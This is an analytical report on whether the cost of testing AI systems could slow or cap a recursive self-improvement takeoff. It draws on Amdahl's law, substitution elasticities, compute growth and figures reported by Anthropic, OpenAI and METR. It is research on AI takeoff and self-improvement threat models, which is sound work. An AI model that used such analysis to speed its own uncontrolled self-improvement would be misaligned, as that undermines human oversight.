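Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments from their own study. Each model read an experiment's description and the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempt, then predicted the experiment's score. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy the noise allows. If the trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

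Judging which ideas are worth pursuing in the first place is harder, and TasteVal didn't measure that. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, looking for pairs where experienced researchers agreed on the better one. It still estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's choices only 77% of the time. If someone could tell with 77% accuracy whether a 2-point change would work, their opinion would be worth about 1,500 tasks in the example above. But the benchmark's 77% measures how often researchers agree with its choices, not how often they correctly predict a proposal's results.

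In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six AI models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but fell far behind people on concrete approaches. Publication doesn't prove that an idea works, so a model could score badly here and still have good ideas.

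Overconfident predictions can be worse than none. If a loop assigns its ideas a 95% chance of working, it will adopt them untested, even if the true figure is 10%. It can check its predictions against past tests, which takes fewer runs than confirming each change because all the tests contribute to one estimate. The check must include changes that the loop predicted would fail, so the loop must sometimes spend runs testing them.

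### Which savings combine

Savings multiply when they reduce different parts of the cost. Pairing reduces the noise in each comparison, and a factorial design uses the same runs for several comparisons, so a self-improvement loop can get the full benefit of both. Better ideas further reduce the cost by reducing the number of comparisons the loop needs.

Other savings overlap. Partial credit helps most on tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails, but a loop that has switched to tasks of middling difficulty has already dropped those. Early stopping saves most on bad candidates, so it saves less in a loop that proposes few of them. A researcher's predictions often rest on small experiments, so combining the predictions with those experiments' results may add little information.

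As tasks get longer, reading off answer probabilities stops working, early stopping causes more delay, and partial credit requires a grader who can mark unfinished work. Pairing and factorial designs still work just as well. Judgement becomes more valuable, because a prediction that replaces 830 runs saves far more time when each run takes a day instead of a minute. It may also become harder to acquire, since a system that waits longer for each result has fewer to learn from.

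For long agent tasks, in a favourable case, choosing tasks of medium difficulty might cut the cost by a factor of 3, partial credit by 1.6 and testing ten changes at once by 5.5, or about 26 altogether. Because the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, this would let a loop detect gains about five times smaller for the same cost. Alternatively, if the failure rate is constant, the saving would offset nearly five doublings of the time horizon, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, but a loop can make this saving only once.

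The saving from judgement is the only one that might keep growing. The 26 shouldn't be multiplied by Opus 5.5's 2.3, because a skilled experimenter already uses some of the same methods. But if efficiency doubles every three months, it is growing faster than the time horizon, which doubles about every four, and would more than make up for longer tasks. Smaller improvements would be harder to make up for, because each halving of the typical gain quadruples the number of runs, which takes two doublings of efficiency to offset. The three-month figure comes from less than a year of models, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months, so efficiency may instead be growing more slowly than the time horizon.

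## How would costly testing change takeoff speed in a model?

Suppose testing takes 30% of each research cycle, and AI makes all the other work ten times faster. The cycle shrinks to 37% of its old length (30% for testing and 7% for the rest), so research goes 2.7 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time at all, testing would still take 30% of the old cycle, so the speedup can never exceed 3.3. This is Amdahl's law again, and the result depends heavily on testing's share:

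| Testing's share of the old cycle | Speedup if the rest is 10 times faster | Speedup if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

(These figures, and those for a growing burden below, are original calculations from simple assumptions and not published forecasts.)

In the 30% example, testing takes 81% of the shortened cycle. Doubling the speed of everything else would raise the overall speedup only from 2.7 to 3.0, while doubling the speed of testing would raise it to 4.5. AI researchers would therefore have good reason to work on faster tests, so assuming a fixed share seems pessimistic. But tests could also get longer as AI improves, which would make that assumption too optimistic.

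### A burden that grows

Amdahl's law deals with time, and a developer can often save time by running more tests at once on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. Suppose a developer's testing compute grows at the same rate, and let τ be the typical effect of a candidate change. If the compute needed for each point gained grows as 1/τ², the added compute can offset τ shrinking by a factor of 1.8 each year. If it grows as 1/τ³, as it does when a loop confirms every step, that factor is 1.5. Offsetting a tenfold fall in τ from today's level would take nearly four years of compute growth under the first rule and nearly six under the second.

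Testing on longer tasks uses the same chips. Under the earlier calculation, based on the number of failures observed, the task-hours needed to confirm a given proportional improvement rise in proportion to the time horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, so the extra testing uses all the new chips. One that doubles every four months requires 8 times as much testing each year, which is 2.4 times what the chips can provide. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, which would require 16 times as much testing each year. Testing needs less computing if the number of tokens grows more slowly than task length. At the low end of AISI's estimates, a horizon that doubles every four months requires 4.3 times as many tokens each year.

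If nothing offset a yearly shortfall of 2.4 times, testing in the 30% example would take 73% of the old cycle's length after one year, and the speedup would fall from 2.7 times to about 1.25. After two years, each cycle would take longer than it did before AI sped up any of the work.

The main offset is that running trained models (inference) is getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Even a 9-fold fall is more than the 8-fold growth in testing. However, part of the fall comes from better chips, which are already included in the 3.3 figure. These prices are also for matching what older systems could do, whereas a self-improvement loop has to test its newest system. That system could cost more per run than the one before it if it works for longer on each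 task.

More efficient tests would also help. If a shortfall grows 2.4-fold a year, the 26-fold saving from better experimental design, a favourable case, would cover it for between three and four years. Better experimental judgement could help for longer.

Chip growth matters much less in a fast takeoff. In six months, the number of chips grows 1.8 times, which lets tests detect effects 1.2 to 1.35 times smaller. If AI progress became ten times faster, a horizon that now doubles every four months would double every 12 days, or 15 times in those six months. Testing on tasks as long as the horizon would then take about 33,000 times as many task-hours. A takeoff that fast could happen only if software made tests need far less compute, or if short tests were good enough to replace long ones.

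### When does progress sustain its own acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues express their condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three factors, which must exceed 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a common scale, and estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain acceleration, those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so replacing 4.7 with 4.8 would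 have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The best available evidence suggests a figure lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey since then, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which by the same arithmetic would be 2% to 4% per point.

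They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but that the response per point is probably rising. The conclusion also depends on the first factor. In one estimate they cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so a 9% response would exceed it.

Testing enters this model through experimental compute. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiments. If a developer divides its budget well, a 1% increase in any of these inputs raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of research spending. Better AI directly improves only the AI researchers, so it raises research effort less when experiments take most of the budget.

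Cunningham and colleagues cite older research which implies that one point of capability is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. By this report's own rough calculation from their figures, even at 30%, AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending for one point to raise total effort by 15%. A developer that spent more than half its research budget on experiments could not reach that 15%. The 15% to 30% figure combines two studies of older models with different tasks, so the share required could be much lower or higher.

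In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If easily checked work speeds up first, the acceleration may not last. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a process that AI can improve with quick tests, and half from one that is expensive to test. Removing the first half entirely would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that stall unless AI also speeds up the part that is expensive to test. Some of the easily tested parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

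AI could improve quickly at software, mathematics and optimising algorithms, where checking is easy, while lagging in other work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, identifies two judgements as the hardest to verify: what to work on and what counts as better. A self-improving AI that couldn't make those judgements would still need people, however easily it could run its other tests.

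### Can researchers replace experiments?

If chips are scarce, a large AI workforce might get the same progress from fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power caps the pace of research, however many AI researchers there are. Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is 0.5.

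*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the choices of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years. If developers responded by using much more computing power per researcher, that suggests the two are easy to substitute for each other.

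Their first model counts all research compute equally and gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that developers used about 2.6% more compute per employee when researchers' pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and researchers therefore looked like strong substitutes.

Their second model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. It therefore counts how many near-frontier experiments a developer can afford. These experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of computing power fell. The model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

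With a fixed number of chips, AI progress in the model can accelerate without limit if computing power and researchers are substitutes and the growing AI workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If computing power and researchers are complements, research effort reaches a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if better algorithms made further proportional improvements easier to find, in which case even a constant human workforce would be enough. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

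We can't tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the employee numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their second model therefore treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant, and they warn that its estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

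Either model could apply to a self-improvement loop, depending on what the loop tests. The first model fits better if a small training run reliably predicts a large one, or a short task predicts a long one. The second fits a loop that must test systems at their full size or current time horizon, because each test then grows with the system. In the second model, more efficient training algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they make those experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion.

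### The case that compute won't stop a takeoff

Several months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, had replied to the general objection that AI progress would run out of experimental compute. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

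Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could find design faults before an experiment starts, analyse each result more fully and stop experiments as soon as the result is clear. They could also use methods that need fewer large experiments, such as prompting, fine-tuning and building better harnesses. Eth and Davidson still think that fixed hardware would slow progress, and they lower their best guess for the return to software research to between about 0.5 and 2. A return above 1 produces acceleration.

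Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how fast AI research could go with unlimited AI labour and a fixed number of chips. If σ were about 0.7, a common estimate for American manufacturing, progress would be limited to about six times its current pace. Forethought considers any limit below ten times implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. At 0.83, the limit is about 30 times the current pace.

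These limits assume that computing power and labour start out equally important. Forethought treats this starting share as a minor detail, but an original calculation with the same formula shows that it has a large effect. The table gives the maximum pace compared with today:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Compute has 30% of the weight | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.71 | 20 | 6 | 2.4 |
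| 0.83 | 410 | 32 | 6 |

If developers divide their budgets well, the weight is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. For a developer that already spends 70% on it, even Forethought's lower value of σ would limit the speedup to a factor of about six.

Forethought argues against relying on estimates from other industries. Those estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but a takeoff could increase AI labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

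Forethought also disputes the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second model. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments had been essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument that the number of these experiments did not strictly limit progress, but the number of researchers was also growing, which could have hidden a weaker limit.

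Forethought's argument about cheaper experiments also leaves out the shrinking size of improvements. With a fixed number of chips, a doubling of software efficiency lets a loop make twice as many test runs. If testing is the only limit and its cost grows as 1/τ², progress accelerates only if typical effects shrink by less than a factor of 1.4 during that doubling. With the 1/τ³ rule, they must shrink by less than 1.26. And if each run also becomes twice as long, the loop gains no extra tests, and any shrinkage in effects slows it down. (These thresholds are original calculations.)

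Forethought concludes that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to stop a software-only takeoff early on, but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. It gives a 10–40% chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) within a year on existing hardware.

Chan and colleagues, writing more than a year later, still describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. They say the limited data suggest that software alone cannot drive an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way.

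### Delay, a lower peak, or no lasting acceleration

Testing could delay or slow a takeoff while still letting it accelerate without limit. It could also cap the pace or end the acceleration. The outcome depends on how the time needed for testing changes as AI improves.

A simple model by Chan and colleagues can be used to compare these outcomes. They average estimates from three areas of AI research and assume full automation, with no shortage of computing power or data. Under these assumptions, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

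The next table is an original extension of that model. Testing takes 30% of the first doubling, and everything else speeds up as before. Testing doesn't overlap with other work, and only the change in testing time differs between the rows:

| Change in testing time with each doubling | Time for nine doublings | Pace after nine doublings | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 24%, like everything else | 17 months | 12 times | Keeps accelerating |
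| Falls 10% | 20 months | 5.7 times | Keeps accelerating |
| Stays the same | 24 months | 2.8 times | Approaches 3.3 times |
| Rises 10% | 30 months | 1.3 times | Slows down |

When testing time falls by 10% with each doubling, testing only delays the takeoff. When testing time stays the same, nine doublings take seven months longer than in the first row. The larger effect is on the final pace, which is less than a quarter as fast. When testing time rises by 10% with each doubling, progress speeds up to 1.5 times its original pace after five doublings and then slows, even though the AI systems keep improving.

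Eth and Davidson's argument about training time depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, even an unlimited number of runs would take only eight months in total. If each takes 90% as long, the total is 20 months. They conclude that long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion, not prevent it. But shortening runs uses up some of the efficiency gains that could have gone into better models. The same reasoning applies to tests, which would also have to keep getting shorter while remaining informative.

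Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that any such cycle can become arbitrarily short. He calls the time needed to complete one feedback loop the generation time. If it has a minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each cycle adds. A minimum lowers the peak growth rate but doesn't prevent a takeoff. Suppose each cycle improves capability by 10% and the cycle shortens from 30 days to a minimum of three. Capability would go from doubling about every seven months to about every three weeks, and would keep growing at that rate until it approached some other limit. If each cycle instead added a fixed amount of capability, growth would become linear once the cycle reached its minimum length.

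Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a related limit to the usual model of an intelligence explosion by restricting how much research can run in parallel. Tests must also run in sequence when each change builds on the result of the last.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models whether a small improvement grows over successive cycles. The outcome depends on R, the ratio of how much the improvement raises later research productivity to how much harder further progress becomes. If R is above 1, improvements amplify each other, and if it is below 1, their effects fade. Testing that slows all research by the same proportion doesn't change R, so it can delay an acceleration but not prevent it.

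The time an improvement takes to start speeding up later research doesn't change R either, but it limits how fast amplification can happen. If R is 1.5 and this delay is six months, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however much research takes place. If the delay is three months, it takes at least about five.

Testing can prevent amplification if it keeps too much of the benefit of better AI from reaching the next system. Suppose R would be 1.5 with no losses. If 40% of the benefit is lost because evaluation can't keep up with the extra proposals, R falls to 0.9, and improvements no longer amplify each other. Always rejecting the same share of good changes slows the loop but doesn't change R. R falls when the share rejected or left waiting grows as AI researchers produce more ideas.

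A small loss would matter most if AI progress were already close to this threshold, and one recent model suggests it might be. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in capability, which lets AI do more research tasks, and in efficiency, which lets AI do more work with the same computing power. Both must give returns above 1 for an explosion to occur. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

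The model leaves out experimental compute, so it doesn't include the cost of testing. If testing reduced the efficiency return by 7%, its central estimate would fall to about 1. But the 95% interval for that return runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a reduction that small would often make no difference to whether an explosion occurred. Uncertainty about the speed of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the model's other inputs combined.

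## Has costly testing slowed AI progress so far?

These models rest largely on guesses about how much research time testing takes. Another way to judge the argument is to check whether costly testing has already slowed AI progress.

In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) posed a closely related puzzle about training. Progress seemed to stay fast, and perhaps to speed up, even though people had two reasons to expect reinforcement learning to slow down. First, as tasks get longer, an AI system must do days' worth of work before anyone can grade the result, so the same computing power yields fewer grades to learn from. Second, developers had already increased the computing power for reinforcement learning by several orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to o1 to o3, and could not quickly do so again.

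Patel (2025) had earlier doubted the approach in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, which described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel thought building them would make little sense if AI systems could soon learn as people do.

A shortage of marks would affect both testing and training, but training can cope with noisier marks. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model after each batch of attempts without testing whether the adjustment helped. Many individual adjustments can be wrong as long as they help on average, as in the loop that keeps any higher score, and the developer can test the result later.

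### Answers to the puzzle

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke suggests that developers may get far more out of the same chips by fixing mistakes. He retells a story that the first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a low-precision format, which can ruin the total. Fixing one such mistake could more than make up for the extra computing that longer tasks need, and the effect would be large enough to confirm easily.

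Goedecke also doubts that anyone can judge the pace of progress well, because we can easily spot the mistakes of a model less capable than we are but not those of a more capable one. This is a fair objection to relying on impressions, but a weaker one to relying on measured trends such as the time horizon. Measured trends can also mislead. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and as one check it fills in the gaps between releases.

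Goedecke's third suggestion is that some abilities depend on traits like persistence. Apple researchers asked models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, and many models failed on the larger versions. Goedecke thinks they failed because they didn't attempt solutions that would take hundreds of steps. He suspects that training on longer tasks made later models more persistent. If so, greater persistence alone could have enabled them to complete much longer tasks, but he has no measurements to support this.

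Larger budgets must explain part of past progress, since developers kept buying chips, but they don't seem to explain why progress got faster. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

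Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. In Ord's constant-failure-rate model, an agent with a time horizon of 1.5 hours fails 11% of 15-minute tasks, and an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails 1%. If the model holds, a developer could make that whole jump by training on 15-minute tasks, and could detect the drop in failures with fewer than 100 runs per system. With the falling failure rate that Ord now prefers, failures on 15-minute tasks drop from 21% to 6%, which is just as easy to detect. (These are original calculations.) The shape of the success curve has changed little as models have improved, so success on short and long tasks has risen together. This is consistent with transfer, but also with developers having trained on tasks of every length.

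Many tasks provide feedback along the way, whereas Patel assumes that the mark comes only at the end. In a test that Anthropic repeats for each new model, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again, so one attempt contains many measurements. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Developers publish little about how they mark the long tasks they train models on, so it's hard to tell how much feedback during tasks has contributed to progress.

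Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects that most reinforcement learning environments can serve directly as evaluations, so the scores a developer collects to train a model also measure its progress at no extra cost. These scores only cover the tasks the model is trained on, so the developer still needs other tests to find out whether the improvement is general.

Finally, many gains have been large enough to detect easily. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. A few dozen tasks would be enough to detect a gain of that size. But a new model combines many changes, and a large total gain doesn't show whether its developers could measure the effect of each one. They may have tested several changes together, or adopted some on judgement alone.

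Large gains and transfer from short tasks seem to me the best supported of these explanations, because both fit measured results. Both would also make testing cheaper, since a developer could use small samples and short tasks.

 

### What the developers report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

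About 65 tasks from each month would be enough to distinguish 46% from 23%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance if OpenAI classified at least that many. A change in the tasks is a more likely explanation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers changed what they delegated, so part of the rise could come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

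OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI adds that its computing power also grew significantly and may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

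Anthropic also had Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Small experiments let the agents improve quickly on a measure that predicted full-scale results poorly.

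Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models to suggest a better next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. If the two models' results differed on 25% of the moments, the smallest gain this test could reliably detect is about 12 points. Five months of progress produced a gain of 13 points, barely above that limit, so a test of this size would miss most single changes that improved judgement slightly.

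### Why these figures do not isolate testing

A higher success rate at research tasks doesn't show how long the tests take. An agent that monitors a training run saves a person's time, but the run takes just as long. OpenAI's count of experiments also doesn't distinguish large experiments from small ones, or tests of finished models from training runs.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by type, using a scheme that Epoch AI developed. One category covers training runs, evaluation runs, hardware and serving, and another covers the analysis of results. The figures count the tokens that coding agents produced, but most of an experiment's cost may come from the chips it runs on.

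Neither OpenAI's September report nor *When AI builds itself* gives the share of time or compute that goes to evaluation. The earlier estimate of 90% for OpenAI covers all experiments, not just tests. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that producing training data takes about 20% of compute. If both figures are right and the data work counts as experimentation, about 70% is left for all other experiments, and testing could be any part of that.

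Better figures may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track. Two METR researchers also note that developers could release much more information about how AI affects their research.

For now, Amdahl's law gives a rough indirect estimate. METR put the pace of Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Suppose AI made some of the work four times faster, in line with the gain Anthropic's engineers reported, and left the rest unchanged. The unchanged part must then have been about 37% of the original research cycle. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) mentions informal staff reports of a twelvefold productivity gain, which would raise that share to 48%. A twofold gain would lower it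 to 5%.

These are original calculations, and they are very sensitive to the assumptions. If half of the earlier progress came from growth in computing power, and that growth continued at the same rate, research must have sped up 2.8 times. With a fourfold gain on the work AI helps with, the share of work it doesn't help with would then be only 14%. That share would include training, meetings and people's decisions as well as tests.

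METR's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had thought that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos Preview. METR had much better access to Anthropic's data than Todd did, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

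### Two sceptical arguments

In Interconnects, Lambert predicts that AI progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He expects AI to become central to research while friction absorbs much of the benefit. He argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers balance many measures and make many ideas work together. Lambert also remembers the excitement over AutoML, software that searched for better model designs, but says it never changed his work as a doctoral student.

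Each additional agent may also add less than the last. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and Lambert thinks few people could find useful work for 30 or 40 agents every day. OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day in October, an elevenfold increase. That equals about two agents running around the clock, still too few to test Lambert's claim.

METR's estimate counts against the view that friction has already cancelled the benefit. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's forecast, because he expected 2026 to feel like a huge step and the losses to matter over several years. Testing is also only one source of friction he describes. Another is that companies will still have to decide who gets scarce chips, and he doubts they will give billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

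The article in Transformer presents a different obstacle. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills that nobody has recorded, such as running huge computing clusters or coordinating dozens of projects. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits this work.

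Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that AI systems could learn to learn from much less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so efficient learning is possible. Davidson also expects money to solve much of the problem, and developers' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. Progress has continued during that rise, which gives his reply some support for tasks that a program can check, but much less for the unrecorded skills that worry Reed.

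A data shortage could easily be mistaken for a testing shortage, because training environments and tests both need realistic tasks and a reliable way to mark them. A developer short of runs needs more chips, but more chips won't help if good tasks are scarce, as METR found with its longest ones.

### Comparing the prediction with the record

If testing had been the main limit on AI progress, several things should have looked different:

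| If testing were the main limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| Faster coding would barely speed up progress | Coding sped up several-fold, and progress at Anthropic roughly doubled |
| Progress would slow as tasks got longer | The time horizon began to double about every four months instead of every seven |
| Ideas would wait for computing power | There are signs of this at both companies |
| AI would improve fastest where checking is cheap | Mostly true |
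| Testing would take a growing share of computing power | Unknown |

The first two observations are the strongest evidence that testing has not been the main limit on progress. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because progress might have sped up more if tests had been free.

Evidence that work is waiting for computing power is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, new security rules in August cut the computing power allocated to its Astra models by 59% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other work ready for those chips. This suggests that computing power was scarce, but they could have wanted it for training as much as for testing.

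Progress has been especially fast in code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Training also works best on those tasks, so progress there would be faster even if comparing two versions of a system were never difficult. OpenAI's success rate at writing code to run finished models is an exception to the pattern, at 25% even though such code is relatively easy to test.

The record also comes from research that people still lead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early evidence that it can't yet. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. Tests could take a larger share of the cycle in a fully automated loop, according to Amdahl's law.

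Testing may also have cost too little at first to slow progress. By the earlier calculation, the task-hours needed to confirm a 10% cut in failures have grown about 600-fold since March 2024, while computing power growing 3.3-fold a year would have grown about 27-fold. But the agents in Anthropic's safety project cost about $22.50 an hour. At that price, and with agents working four times as fast as people, confirming a 10% cut would have cost less than $2,000 for both systems in March 2024 and would cost about $1 million now. The current cost is 1% to 2% of Hugging Face's figure for training a leading model. For most of this period, then, developers could have afforded to confirm every change of that size.
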